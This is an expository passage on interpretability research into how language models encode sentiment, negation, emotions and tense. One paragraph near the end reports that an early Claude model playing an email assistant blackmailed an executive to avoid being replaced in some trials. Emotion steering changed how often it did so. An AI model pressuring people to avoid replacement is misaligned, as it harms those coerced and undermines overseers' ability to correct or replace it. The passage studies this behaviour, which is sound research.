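The sentiment direction is present from the start, because the learned vectors for favourable and unfavourable adjectives already form separate clusters, but it becomes more general in later layers. One test used k-means clusters fitted to adjectives in GPT-2 small to classify adverbs in sentences about a traveller who walks somewhere in a cheerful or gloomy manner. The clusters classified the adverbs no better than chance before the first layer, but 84 per cent of them correctly by layer 6. Accuracy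 then fell towards the output.

### Reversing the prediction

To test whether a model uses the direction, the researchers paired favourable texts with unfavourable ones and patched Pythia-1.4B along each direction, one layer at a time. They counted how often patching changed whether the model gave favourable or unfavourable words the higher probability.

They ran the same test on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the film-review collection that had earlier served to test the sentiment neuron. These were all phrases that the model classified correctly before patching. The directions still came from the invented reviews. For each method, the table gives the share of predictions that switched in its best layer:

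| Direction | Invented reviews | Real reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five methods clearly beat the random direction on both datasets, so the direction does affect the model's judgement. The estimated size of the effect on real reviews depends heavily on whether DAS is reliable. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit its training data and push activations outside their normal range. On the invented reviews, it moved the logit difference by 110 per cent, overshooting the value for the opposite review. Overfitting to the template can't explain the 53.5 per cent on real reviews, because their phrases weren't in the DAS training data. But DAS also did well at making models choose between arbitrary words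 in the CausalGym experiments, so part of its lead may come from its ability to force an output. The 12 to 17 per cent from the other methods is a safer minimum estimate.

The directions worked best on real reviews when the researchers fitted and applied them near the middle of the model, which is consistent with the result for adverbs. Tigges and colleagues speculate that the model forms abstract concepts in its middle layers.

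### What "not" does to the word after it

A model that only added up favourable and unfavourable words would misjudge "Don't doubt it". The researchers therefore collected 27 examples of negated words and measured the sentiment direction at each negated word. Because that word comes after the negation, the model's representation of it can reflect the negation.

In GPT-2 small, the value of "doubt" was negative in the first layer and positive by layer 10. The sign reversed in 96 per cent of the examples with the DAS and k-means directions, in all of them with the probe, and in 78 per cent with PCA. The size of the reversal varied more. With DAS, the typical word ended up on the other side of the average, slightly further from it than it had started, but with PCA it got less than half as far.

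The feed-forward layers seem to help compute sentiment. Tigges and colleagues looked for neurons whose output points strongly along the sentiment direction, and found one in layer 3 that responds to "hesitate" when it follows a negation. They traced its inputs by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". One input came from an attention head in layer 1 that attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if it is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". Another came from a neuron in layer 2 that is active at "hesitate" after "always" and inactive after "not". Other neurons respond to negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't", and one responds to "but" after "not bad". The researchers call these examples anecdotal. Their study concentrated on attention heads, and they list its neglect of feed-forward layers as a gap.

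To reverse the sentiment of "bad" in "not bad", the model might suppress whatever "bad" suggests or build a new representation of the whole phrase. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in two larger open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using factual prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They found that the models do both, but that building a new representation matters more. Attention first carries "not" to the negated word. Attention in the middle layers then moves a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For more than 80 per cent of the prompts, the output of these middle layers promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". The first step matches what happens to "doubt" in GPT-2, but the rest may not work the same way for sentiment.

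Zhou and colleagues also found that a model can process a negation correctly and still give the wrong answer. Llama chose correctly for 95.2 per cent of the prompts without a negation but only 50.5 per cent of those with one, producing errors like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet adding the negation shifted its logits in the right direction 97.4 per cent of the time. Late attention heads were promoting words that often occur near "fly", whatever came before it. When the researchers restricted attention in the later layers, so that each token could draw only on itself and the text's uninformative first token, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8 per cent. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best starting layer they tried, but accuracy rose in all six models they tested.

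Locating negation in particular layers of GPT-2 has proved harder. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) patched activations from sentences with "can" into matching sentences with "cannot", "never" and similar words. The most influential attention heads were in layers 4 to 6, within the range where "doubt" changes sign. By the researchers' measure, switching off these heads weakened the model's response to negation on their own template sentences but slightly strengthened it on xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs. Switching off random heads had almost no effect on either dataset, so the chosen heads clearly influence how GPT-2 treats negation. However, the evidence that they form a negation circuit is weak, because the direction of their effect depends on the dataset.

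Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, points to different layers. Hatua trained a linear probe to read sentiment from the last layer, then patched each of the twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, and measured how the probe's output changed. In layers 0 to 3, the effect of an emotive word hardly depended on its context, which supports the idea that the model starts with the sentiment of single words. Negation and sarcasm had their largest effects in layer 11, and Hatua concludes that the model takes context into account mainly in layers 8 to 11.

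That conclusion is too strong. Swapping "incredible" for "abysmal" also had its largest effect in layer 11, even though the model needs no context to tell the sentiment of these words apart. A patch in a late layer carries over everything that earlier layers have computed, and this one was also next to the probe. The result may therefore show where sentiment information ends up rather than where the model computes it. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, describing 14 types of context but reporting results for 15, and listing one type as peaking both early and late.

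### The route through GPT-2

Once the model has a value for each emotive word, it must move that information to the last token, where it predicts the next word. Tigges and colleagues traced the route for the invented reviews with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They started with the attention heads that most affected the output, checked which tokens these heads attended to, and then searched for the earlier heads that supplied their input.

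A sentiment circuit found in GPT-2 small has nine attention heads. In a review that ends "Conclusion: This movie is", three heads in layers 6 and 7 operate at the "movie" in that ending. They attend to the review's earlier adjective and verb, and add sentiment information to the residual stream at "movie", which is a neutral word. The other six heads, in layers 8 to 11, operate at the final "is". Some attend directly to the adjective and verb, one attends mainly to "movie", and at least one attends to all three. Together they push the prediction towards "great" or "terrible".

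The model gathers information on an intermediate token, here "movie", and later heads read it from there. The researchers call this the summarization motif. It plays a minor part in this circuit, where most of the sentiment information goes directly from the emotive words to the final token. Patching the output of the two main summarizing heads on its way to the later heads changed the logit difference by only 7 and 4 per cent.

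The researchers patched activations at the adjective and verb to measure how much of the circuit's effect depends on the sentiment direction. Patching along all directions reversed 97 per cent of predictions and reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching along the sentiment direction alone reversed 58.3 per cent of predictions and reduced the logit difference by 54.8 per cent. The sentiment direction therefore accounts for most of the circuit's effect, but a good part depends on other directions.

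The nine heads are also unlikely to be the whole mechanism. The researchers included only heads whose effect exceeded a threshold, and lowering it had already added three. They expect they missed some circuitry, perhaps because the model spreads the computation over many components, or because other components compensate when researchers disable one.

### Sentiment stored on commas

Commas turned out to matter much more in a harder task, even though they describe nothing and, unlike the second "movie", are not what the next word will describe. Each text in this task introduces two people with opposite tastes, using phrases such as "John hates parties," and "Mark loves parties," each followed by a few more words to the same effect. Both men are then invited to a gala, and the text ends "John feels very". The model has to use John's attitude rather than Mark's to prefer "nervous" to "excited".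 Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do this.

The most important attention heads in this model operated at the repeated "John" and at "feels". They attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties", and less to the words before it, and added the information they found to the residual streams of "John" and "feels". Other heads, some of them in later layers, then moved this information from those two tokens to the final "very". The researchers did not fully trace the heads that put sentiment on the comma.

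A model may attend to a comma without getting sentiment from it. The researchers therefore patched the commas and the words before them separately, using texts with the opposite attitudes. They froze the attention patterns because the model might otherwise have attended to other tokens instead of the patched commas. Patching the whole phrase reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent, about as much as patching only the words before them, which reduced it by 38 per cent.

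Distance seems to increase this reliance. The researchers placed irrelevant text after each statement of taste, such as a remark about a red hat, and compared the effect of patching the full stop with the effect of patching the words before it:

| Irrelevant tokens | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of preceding words |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, the full stops mattered 15 per cent more than the words. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may matter even more in models that process longer texts. They tested only short gaps in one kind of story, and they describe their evidence as a first step.

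The test on real text used reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. The researchers removed the DAS sentiment direction from every token in every layer, and accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model had 50 points to lose and lost 38 of them:

38 / 50 = 76% of its above-chance accuracy

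Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent. The researchers then removed the sentiment direction only at commas, and accuracy fell by 18 points:

18 / 50 = 36% of its above-chance accuracy

Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of the total drop in accuracy (18 / 38, or 47 per cent). The size of this effect is more striking because the reviewers' commas did not necessarily come at the end of an opinion. The logit difference gives a lower estimate of about a quarter, since it fell by 71 per cent when the researchers removed the direction everywhere and by 18 per cent when they removed it at commas. The two measures can differ because accuracy changes only when the model's classification of a review flips, and a small change in the logit difference can flip a borderline case.

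A further experiment replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation. Accuracy fell by 19 points, hardly more than the 18 points lost when only the sentiment direction was removed. For this task, almost all the useful information at the commas seems to have been along the sentiment direction.

### Punctuation in other models

If models generally store summaries on punctuation, they should do so for other kinds of information too. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, using short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion to answer true, false or unknown. Then they set activations to zero, either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. Punctuation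 counts as necessary in a layer if the model fails without the activations there, and as sufficient if the model succeeds with only those activations.

The question mark token was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, in one of the DeepSeek model's 24, and in none of Gemma's. Even the GPT-2 result is less impressive than it sounds, because the question mark comes at the end of the puzzle, where a model of this kind normally produces its answer. The last layers would need that token in any case.

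A second experiment by Chauhan and colleagues is closer to the work on commas. They replaced the activation of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the activation of the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. If the full stop stores a summary of its sentence, this swap should also transfer the fact that Ben is purple. In the DeepSeek model, the transfer succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in most layers but about 60 per cent in layer 4. Success in GPT-2 also peaked in layer 4, but the swap had almost no effect in Gemma. The three models differ in size, design and training, so the experiment can't show why their results differ.

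*LLM-Microscope* (2025) took a simpler approach and deleted punctuation and common function words from the input. Performance fell consistently on tasks that needed specialist knowledge or a long context, which the paper takes as a sign that models store context on these "filler" tokens. But the deletions also make the text unlike most of the model's training data, which alone could lower performance. Neither of these 2025 papers tested sentiment. They suggest that some models do store summaries on punctuation, but that researchers should check for this in each new model.

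### Good news and bad news

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that a model handles favourable and unfavourable sentiment in different layers. This would be unexpected if the two were opposite ends of the same direction, as the account so far treats them. The paper follows up a 2026 discovery of emotion representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking which layers are responsible for them. It studies three small models trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B.

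Venkatesh wrote 100 sets of three sentences about studies, careers and personal life. In one set, the good news is "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the bad news replaces "accepted into" with "rejected from", and the neutral sentence mentions an email about the programme. Venkatesh patched activations from the good or the bad sentence into the neutral one, layer by layer. Both patches go into the same neutral sentence, so the topic can't explain a difference between their effects. Venkatesh measured the effect as the average log probability of words like "congratulations" and "wonderful" minus that of a second group of words.

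The layer with the largest effect was typically 53 to 66 per cent of the way through the model for good news and 14 to 27 per cent for bad news. The difference was highly significant in all three models. Venkatesh suggests that the models may have something like the human tendency to react faster to threats than to rewards, or that words like "rejected" and "failed" may simply be easier to recognize without context.

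This result may simply reflect how Venkatesh defines the peak, which is the layer with the maximum change in score. Patching in bad news should lower the score, so its strongest effect would be the largest fall. Venkatesh does not mention reversing the sign for bad news, and without that step the method would select the layer where bad news lowered the score least. This could well be an early layer, before attention has carried much information to the end of the sentence. However, sentences with larger peak effects also had more negative scores, which counts against this explanation because it is what one would expect if the peak measured the strength of the bad news.

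Another weakness is that only one word in the second group, "sorry", is clearly negative. The others are "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary" and "received". When Venkatesh repeated the measurement with plainly negative words such as "failed" and "rejected", the average scores kept the right sign, but this check covered only the models' overall responses, not the layers.

Steering also worked better with the direction for good news than with the one for bad news. Venkatesh took the difference between the mean activations for good and neutral sentences at the typical peak layer, and added it to 50 neutral sentences, such as one about borrowing a library book. The score rose for every sentence in Llama and the smaller Qwen model, and for 92 per cent in the larger Qwen model. Subtracting the same direction lowered the score for 70 to 84 per cent of sentences. The direction for bad news, taken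 from the early layers, had the opposite of the intended effect in Llama and did little in the Qwen models. If the models processed bad news in those layers, a direction from them should have worked better. The evidence for a good-news direction in the middle layers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the models process bad news separately in the early layers.

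## Is sentiment a single direction?

The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia treated sentiment as a single axis running from unfavourable to favourable texts. If that is right, a delighted review and a politely approving one differ only in how far along the axis they lie. Alternatively, a model may have several related features, such as delight, relief and approval, and the axis may be their average. Researchers who fit a direction to enough labelled texts would find one in either case, so finding one doesn't show which account is correct.

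*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) makes the second reading precise. It defines a concept subspace as the span of directions y₁, …, y_K, which is the set of all vectors made by adding multiples of them. One direction spans a line, and two span a plane. Sentiment is a single direction if K = 1 is enough to represent it. In GPT-2, patching along the sentiment direction reversed far fewer predictions than patching the whole activation, which hints that one direction isn't enough.

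We might also expect sentiment to be a family of directions with a strong average because related meanings tend to occur together. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) revisits Osgood's ratings from the 1950s, whose three main dimensions ran from good to bad, strong to weak and active to passive. The paper suggests that related features overlap in a model because they go together in language and thought, rather than because the model lacks the space to keep them separate. If books usually describe kind people as warm and gentle too, the directions for all three words will have a common component.

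### One event in sixteen versions

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, compared the two readings by holding the event constant. They had GPT-4o write texts about 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event has a good and a bad outcome, and each outcome is written in eight versions, four for different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), which gives 3,536 texts. In the casual version of the restaurant's bad outcome, the guests "got a confusing message about the time change", while the formal version expresses regret about unnecessary delays for the patrons.

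The researchers recorded the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. For each pair of texts, they subtracted the bad outcome's activation from the good outcome's. They averaged these differences over 155 events and scaled the result to length one to get the shared sentiment direction. They tested it on 33 other events.

Averaged over all four tones or all four audiences, the new differences pointed almost exactly along the shared direction, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. But in a typical individual pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference.

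A small invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose these are the differences between the good and bad versions of one event:

| Tone | Good minus bad |
| --- | --- |
| Formal | (1, 2, 0) |
| Casual | (1, −2, 0) |
| Enthusiastic | (1, 0, 2) |
| Restrained | (1, 0, −2) |

The average is (1, 0, 0), so the shared direction is the first axis, and the average for another event with the same pattern would have a cosine similarity of 1 with this one. But each individual difference has a squared length of 1² + 2² = 5, and the shared direction accounts for only 1 of this, or 20 per cent. The leftover has a length of 2, which is 89 per cent of the whole difference's length of √5 (about 2.24). In the three real models, the leftover's length was 83 to 91 per cent of the whole.

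Averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair, so these results don't yet favour either reading. In the invented example the leftover depends on tone, but it could just as well depend on the event. A text where guests have to wait and one where they don't differ in more than sentiment, and the leftover includes those other differences too.

Du and colleagues therefore checked whether the leftover follows a pattern. They averaged the leftovers for each tone over the training events, then assigned each leftover from a new event to the tone with the nearest average. As a baseline, they repeated this many times with shuffled tone labels. The real labels beat the 95th percentile of the shuffled results by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone, and the same test for audience gave margins of 5 to 33 points. Some of the leftover is therefore systematic, meaning that the step from bad to good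 differs between formal and casual text in a way that carries over to new events. These margins don't measure how large that part is, and most of the leftover could still come from the events' subject matter, such as restaurants and reservations.

The researchers next removed these patterns. For each model and layer, they took the three directions that separate the average leftovers of the four tones and erased them from the differences for new events, leaving the shared direction intact. Their measures of tone fell to between 46 and 54 per cent of the original values. Doing the same for audience left 54 to 64 per cent. Erasing three random directions had no effect, and erasing directions fitted to shuffled labels left 97 to 99 per cent. Because the researchers did this arithmetic on recorded activations, the test locates the information but can't show that a model uses it.

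Du and colleagues prompted Llama to write a sentence in one tone while steering it towards another, along a direction at right angles to the shared sentiment direction. In blind comparisons with sentences written under four control conditions, GPT-4o chose the steered sentence as the better match for the target tone in 92.8 per cent of 608 cases. The outcome stayed good or bad as requested in 150 of the 152 steered sentences. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same comparisons and chose the steered sentence 93.6 per cent of the time.

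This is good evidence that Llama can change its tone without changing its sentiment, but weaker evidence that sentiment itself has several parts. The steering directions come from comparing activations between tones, averaged over good and bad outcomes, not from the residuals of the sentiment differences. The result is compatible with a single sentiment axis, since it suggests that tone is a separate concept with its own directions.

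### 171 emotions in Claude

Texts with the same sentiment can also express different emotions. Joy and relief are both pleasant, and fear and anger are both unpleasant, but people write different things when they feel each one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such distinctions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model developed by Anthropic, where they work.

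They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, covering 100 topics. Then they ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is

v_emotion = average over its own stories − average over all emotions

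Finally, they removed from each vector the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, because unrelated properties of a text had sometimes affected the readings.

The first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and explains 26 per cent of the variance. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, it correlates with valence at r = 0.81. The second component explains 15 per cent of the variance and correlates at r = 0.66 with arousal, the emotional intensity that separates outrage from nostalgia. The researchers treat this as a sanity check, since even simple word vectors might produce a similar pattern.

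Valence is the largest single difference between emotions in Claude, but other differences account for about three-quarters of the variance. When the researchers sorted the emotion vectors into ten clusters, sadness and grief fell into one cluster and anger and hostility into another, though all four are unpleasant.

The vectors also respond to different things in different layers. In one experiment, a user writes that they feel great because they took some Tylenol (paracetamol) and their pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. Two versions of the message differ only in the dose, which is 1,000 milligrams in one and a life-threatening 8,000 in the other. Early layers show no clear difference between them, but in later layers the activation along the "terrified" vector is much higher for the larger dose, especially at the colon just before the model's reply. The user's words are cheerful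 in both versions, so the later layers must be combining the dose with the rest of the message.

A second message has two versions, which say that things in a ten-year marriage have lately been "really hard" or "really good" and then describe an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the model's representations of the two versions differ mainly at the word "hard" or "good". In late layers, they continue to differ throughout the description of the party, and the "happy" vector is considerably more active before the reply to the "really good" version.

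The third experiment compared statements of feeling an emotion with statements of not feeling it. At the emotion word, both versions activate the matching vector in early layers. By the late layers, the activation in the negated version has dropped to nearly zero. Putting "don't" before "doubt" had a similar effect in GPT-2, except that the value for "doubt" changed sign. A drop to nearly zero is what one would expect if each emotion had its own feature, because someone who isn't happy isn't necessarily sad.

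### A circle, a V and many other dimensions

Psychologists have mapped emotions by valence and arousal in two ways. James Russell's 1980 model arranges them in a circle. More recent work often uses a V, with neutral at the bottom and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms, because arousal tends to rise as feelings become more pleasant or more unpleasant. Researchers have reported both shapes in language models.

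Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found the circle in one Llama and two Qwen models. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from labelled Reddit comments, asked each model to rate the emotion words for valence and arousal, and fitted two axes that predict these ratings from the vectors. In Llama, the first principal component had a correlation of up to 0.89 with the valence ratings, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Combining several components raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.87. Valence is thus close to one direction in the data, while arousal is a mixture of several. The emotions form only a rough circle. Even in each model's best layer, their distances from its centre had a standard deviation of about 25 to 36 per cent of the average distance.

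The results were weaker in a test on 44,728 individual words. Positions along the valence axis correlated with human ratings at 0.71, but positions along the arousal axis correlated at only 0.23. Sun and colleagues explain that arousal depends on the situation, which can't be known from a single word.

Steering Llama towards higher arousal made its writing more intense, by half a point on a five-point scale, with a negligible change in valence. But steering valence up or down also raised arousal, by 0.49 and 0.22 points respectively. This fits the V, in which arousal rises as valence moves away from neutral in either direction.

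Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found the V directly in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. They trained a classifier to tell each pair of emotions apart, used its accuracy as the distance between the two, and drew the map that best preserved these distances. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal significantly better than maps with shuffled labels in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

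The V is a curve, so a straight axis can only approximate it. Choi and Weber compared straight-line distances between emotions with distances along chains of neighbouring emotions. For the middle 80 per cent of pairs in Gemma, the distance along the chain was 1.0 to 1.8 times the straight-line distance. They consider this curvature modest and conclude that linear methods remain usable. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) reports something similar for sentence embeddings (single vectors for whole sentences), where neutral sentences lie off the line from negative to positive instead of in the middle of it.

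Choi and Weber also found that two dimensions miss much of the variation among emotions. By their measure of effective dimensionality, the 20 emotions in Gemma occupied about 17 dimensions. However, 20 equally spaced points need 19 dimensions, and Gemma's classifiers made the distances nearly equal, with an average accuracy above 90 per cent in every layer. Part of the spread across dimensions may therefore come from the measure, and Choi and Weber also attribute some of it to noise.

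The choice of baseline can even hide the valence axis. If happiness and sadness are opposites, their vectors should have a negative cosine similarity, as they do in Claude. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found no negative similarity between opposite emotions in any of the small models tested. The lowest similarity between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32. However, Jeong warns that all activations in these models point in roughly similar directions. In the model that produced the 0.32 result, even unrelated neutral sentences had an average similarity of 0.81.

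A second explanation is that Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text from each emotion, whereas the Anthropic researchers subtracted the average over all emotions. Suppose that, relative to neutral text, happiness is at (1, 2) and sadness at (−1, 2), where the first number is valence and the second is whatever distinguishes emotional text from neutral text. Their cosine similarity is 0.6. Subtracting their average, (0, 2), gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a similarity of −1. The choice of which average to subtract can make the same two emotions look similar or opposite, so Jeong's result doesn't show that small models lack a valence axis.

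*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) compares the valence and sentiment directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. The researchers made the valence direction by subtracting the average of four unpleasant emotions from the average of four pleasant ones, and the sentiment direction from labelled film reviews or tweets. The two directions initially had cosine similarities of only 0.04 to 0.23. A single component explains over 99 per cent of the variance in neutral text, and removing it from the emotion vectors raised the similarities to between 0.55 and 0.72, or angles of 44 to 57 degrees. The directions are clearly related, but they are not interchangeable.

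### Removing the valence axis

If a model represents sentiment along a single axis, removing that axis should destroy the model's ability to tell good reviews from bad. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) tested this with an axis made without any sentiment labels. To make the axis, Radwan collected about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations within each category, and took the first principal component of the nine averages.

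In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this axis ranked a random favourable film-review sentence above a random unfavourable one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. With only the nine category names in place of the passages, the axis did no better than chance.

Radwan then ablated the axis at every token and in every layer, and measured how accurately the models' activations still revealed the sentiment of film-review sentences. For comparison, Radwan removed three random directions from each model, one at a time:

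| Model | Accuracy before | Axis removed | Average loss, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 0.08 points |

Removing the valence axis caused losses of 5.5, 15.8 and 37.2 points. Accuracy fell to chance in Qwen3-8B, which looks like strong support for a single axis, but Llama kept most of its ability.

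Radwan took the answers in this experiment from a classifier trained on the unaltered activations, not from the models. A classifier that puts most of its weight on one direction will fail when that direction is missing, even if the model could still use sentiment information from other directions. The steering results are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Adding the axis to the activations changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma models, even though ablation caused the largest loss in a Qwen model. Radwan therefore does not claim that the axis is the only cause of sentiment classification.

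The random directions are also a weak control. Activations in these models have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction usually contains almost none of an activation, and removing that direction changes almost nothing. Khan and colleagues measured this problem, scoring the models' own answers by comparing the probabilities of the words "positive" and "negative". Removing all seven dimensions spanned by their eight emotion vectors lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller Qwen model and 9.7 in the larger one, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than a point. But the emotion dimensions contained 4.7 and 8.1 per cent of the activations' squared length, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 per cent for the random ones.

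For each text, they then scaled down the removal of the emotion dimensions until it changed the activations as much as the random removal did. The extra loss on tweets shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points. On film reviews it was 0.7 and 0.6 points, neither of which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The original losses could still be real despite these small numbers, because matching the sizes left in place most of what the models might rely on. On average, it removed only about two-fifths of the emotion component in the smaller model and a fifth in the larger one. The matched test shows that a change of a given size has more effect along the emotion directions than along random ones on tweets, and perhaps also on film reviews, but it doesn't measure how much the models depend on the emotion directions in total. The losses for Radwan's axis were large, but it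 has not had a test of this kind, so it is unclear how much loss an equal change along some other prominent direction would cause.

### What valence leaves out

A single sentiment axis can't represent two people's attitudes at once, such as those of a furious customer and a calm clerk. Sofroniew and colleagues studied how Claude represents both by generating dialogues in which they set each speaker's emotion independently. They found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other person. The two sets have almost the same internal layout, with fear close to anxiety in both, but the two vectors for the same emotion are nearly at right angles. The sets aren't specific to the user or the assistant, and appear equally in dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2".

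The researchers also looked for a record of a character's mood that would be present at every token, even when the character was hiding the emotion or talking about something else. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue. Its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. They concluded that Claude either stores such moods in a form that linear methods miss or does not need to store them, because attention can retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier tokens. Pythia did something similar when it retrieved John's attitude from a comma.

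Other experiments tested what the vectors do, starting with how they relate to Claude's stated preferences. The researchers wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose one from every possible pair, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

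Steering the model by adding the "blissful" vector while it processed an activity raised that activity's preference score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85). Pleasant emotions generally made an activity more attractive and unpleasant ones made it less so, so valence explains much of the behaviour here.

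The vectors represent concepts of emotions, which a model needs to predict what people and characters will write. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, states that the findings don't reveal whether language models feel anything or have subjective experiences.

In another test, valence explained much less. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate despite their opposite valence, so "sad" had the opposite effect to "desperate" even though both are unpleasant.

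This is better evidence for a family of features than the large leftovers in the tone experiment, because it comes from the model's behaviour, while the leftovers may mostly reflect the events described. The family has a dominant axis, which may be nearly enough for sorting film reviews. But its exact direction depends on the texts used to find it, and we can't use it to predict what a model will do when the difference between two unpleasant emotions matters.

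## How is tense encoded in English?

Nobody has a complete list of sentiments, but grammarians can list every combination of tense and aspect in English. If "will" counts as a future tense, three tenses and four aspects give twelve forms:

| | Past | Present | Future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | she walked | she walks | she will walk |
| Progressive | she was walking | she is walking | she will be walking |
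| Perfect | she had walked | she has walked | she will have walked |
| Perfect progressive | she had been walking | she has been walking | she will have been walking |

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) looked for this grid of tense and aspect in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A model could store the twelve forms as unrelated items, or represent tense and aspect as two separate properties and combine them. Most earlier studies could not distinguish between these possibilities because they compared only past with present.

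### Reading tense and aspect from a sentence

The researchers started with 692 sentences from an annotated collection, each with a single verb. Some forms had fewer than ten examples, so they used GPT-4o to generate more, bringing the total to 1,543. The test set was 281 sentences from BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks for language models.

A form like "will have been walking" spans several tokens, so the probes worked on whole sentences. For each layer, the researchers summed the activations of a sentence's N tokens and divided by √N. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a class's members that a probe identifies with the share of its predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. In the best layers, the probes scored 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect in both models. For the twelve combinations of tense and aspect, they scored 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in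 Qwen.

The scores for tense and aspect were already above 0.9 at the embedding layer, before any attention head had moved information between words. The sum of the token vectors at this layer reflects which words a sentence contains, but not their order. A sentence containing "will" is probably in the future tense, and one with "been" and an "-ing" form is probably perfect progressive. The high scores therefore show mainly that tense can be predicted from which words are present, as it could when Conneau and colleagues averaged ready-made word vectors. The model's own contribution is the improvement in later layers, which was largest for the twelve combined forms.

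Klerings and colleagues then used a variant of LDA to find a direction for each tense and each aspect:

d = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖

For the past tense, m is the average activation of the past-tense sentences, and C is their covariance matrix. C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C, which replaces the ordinary inverse when there are fewer sentences than dimensions. This variant of LDA computes each direction from one class alone, whereas ordinary LDA compares two classes. Any pattern among the directions therefore comes from the activations, not from a comparison built into the method.

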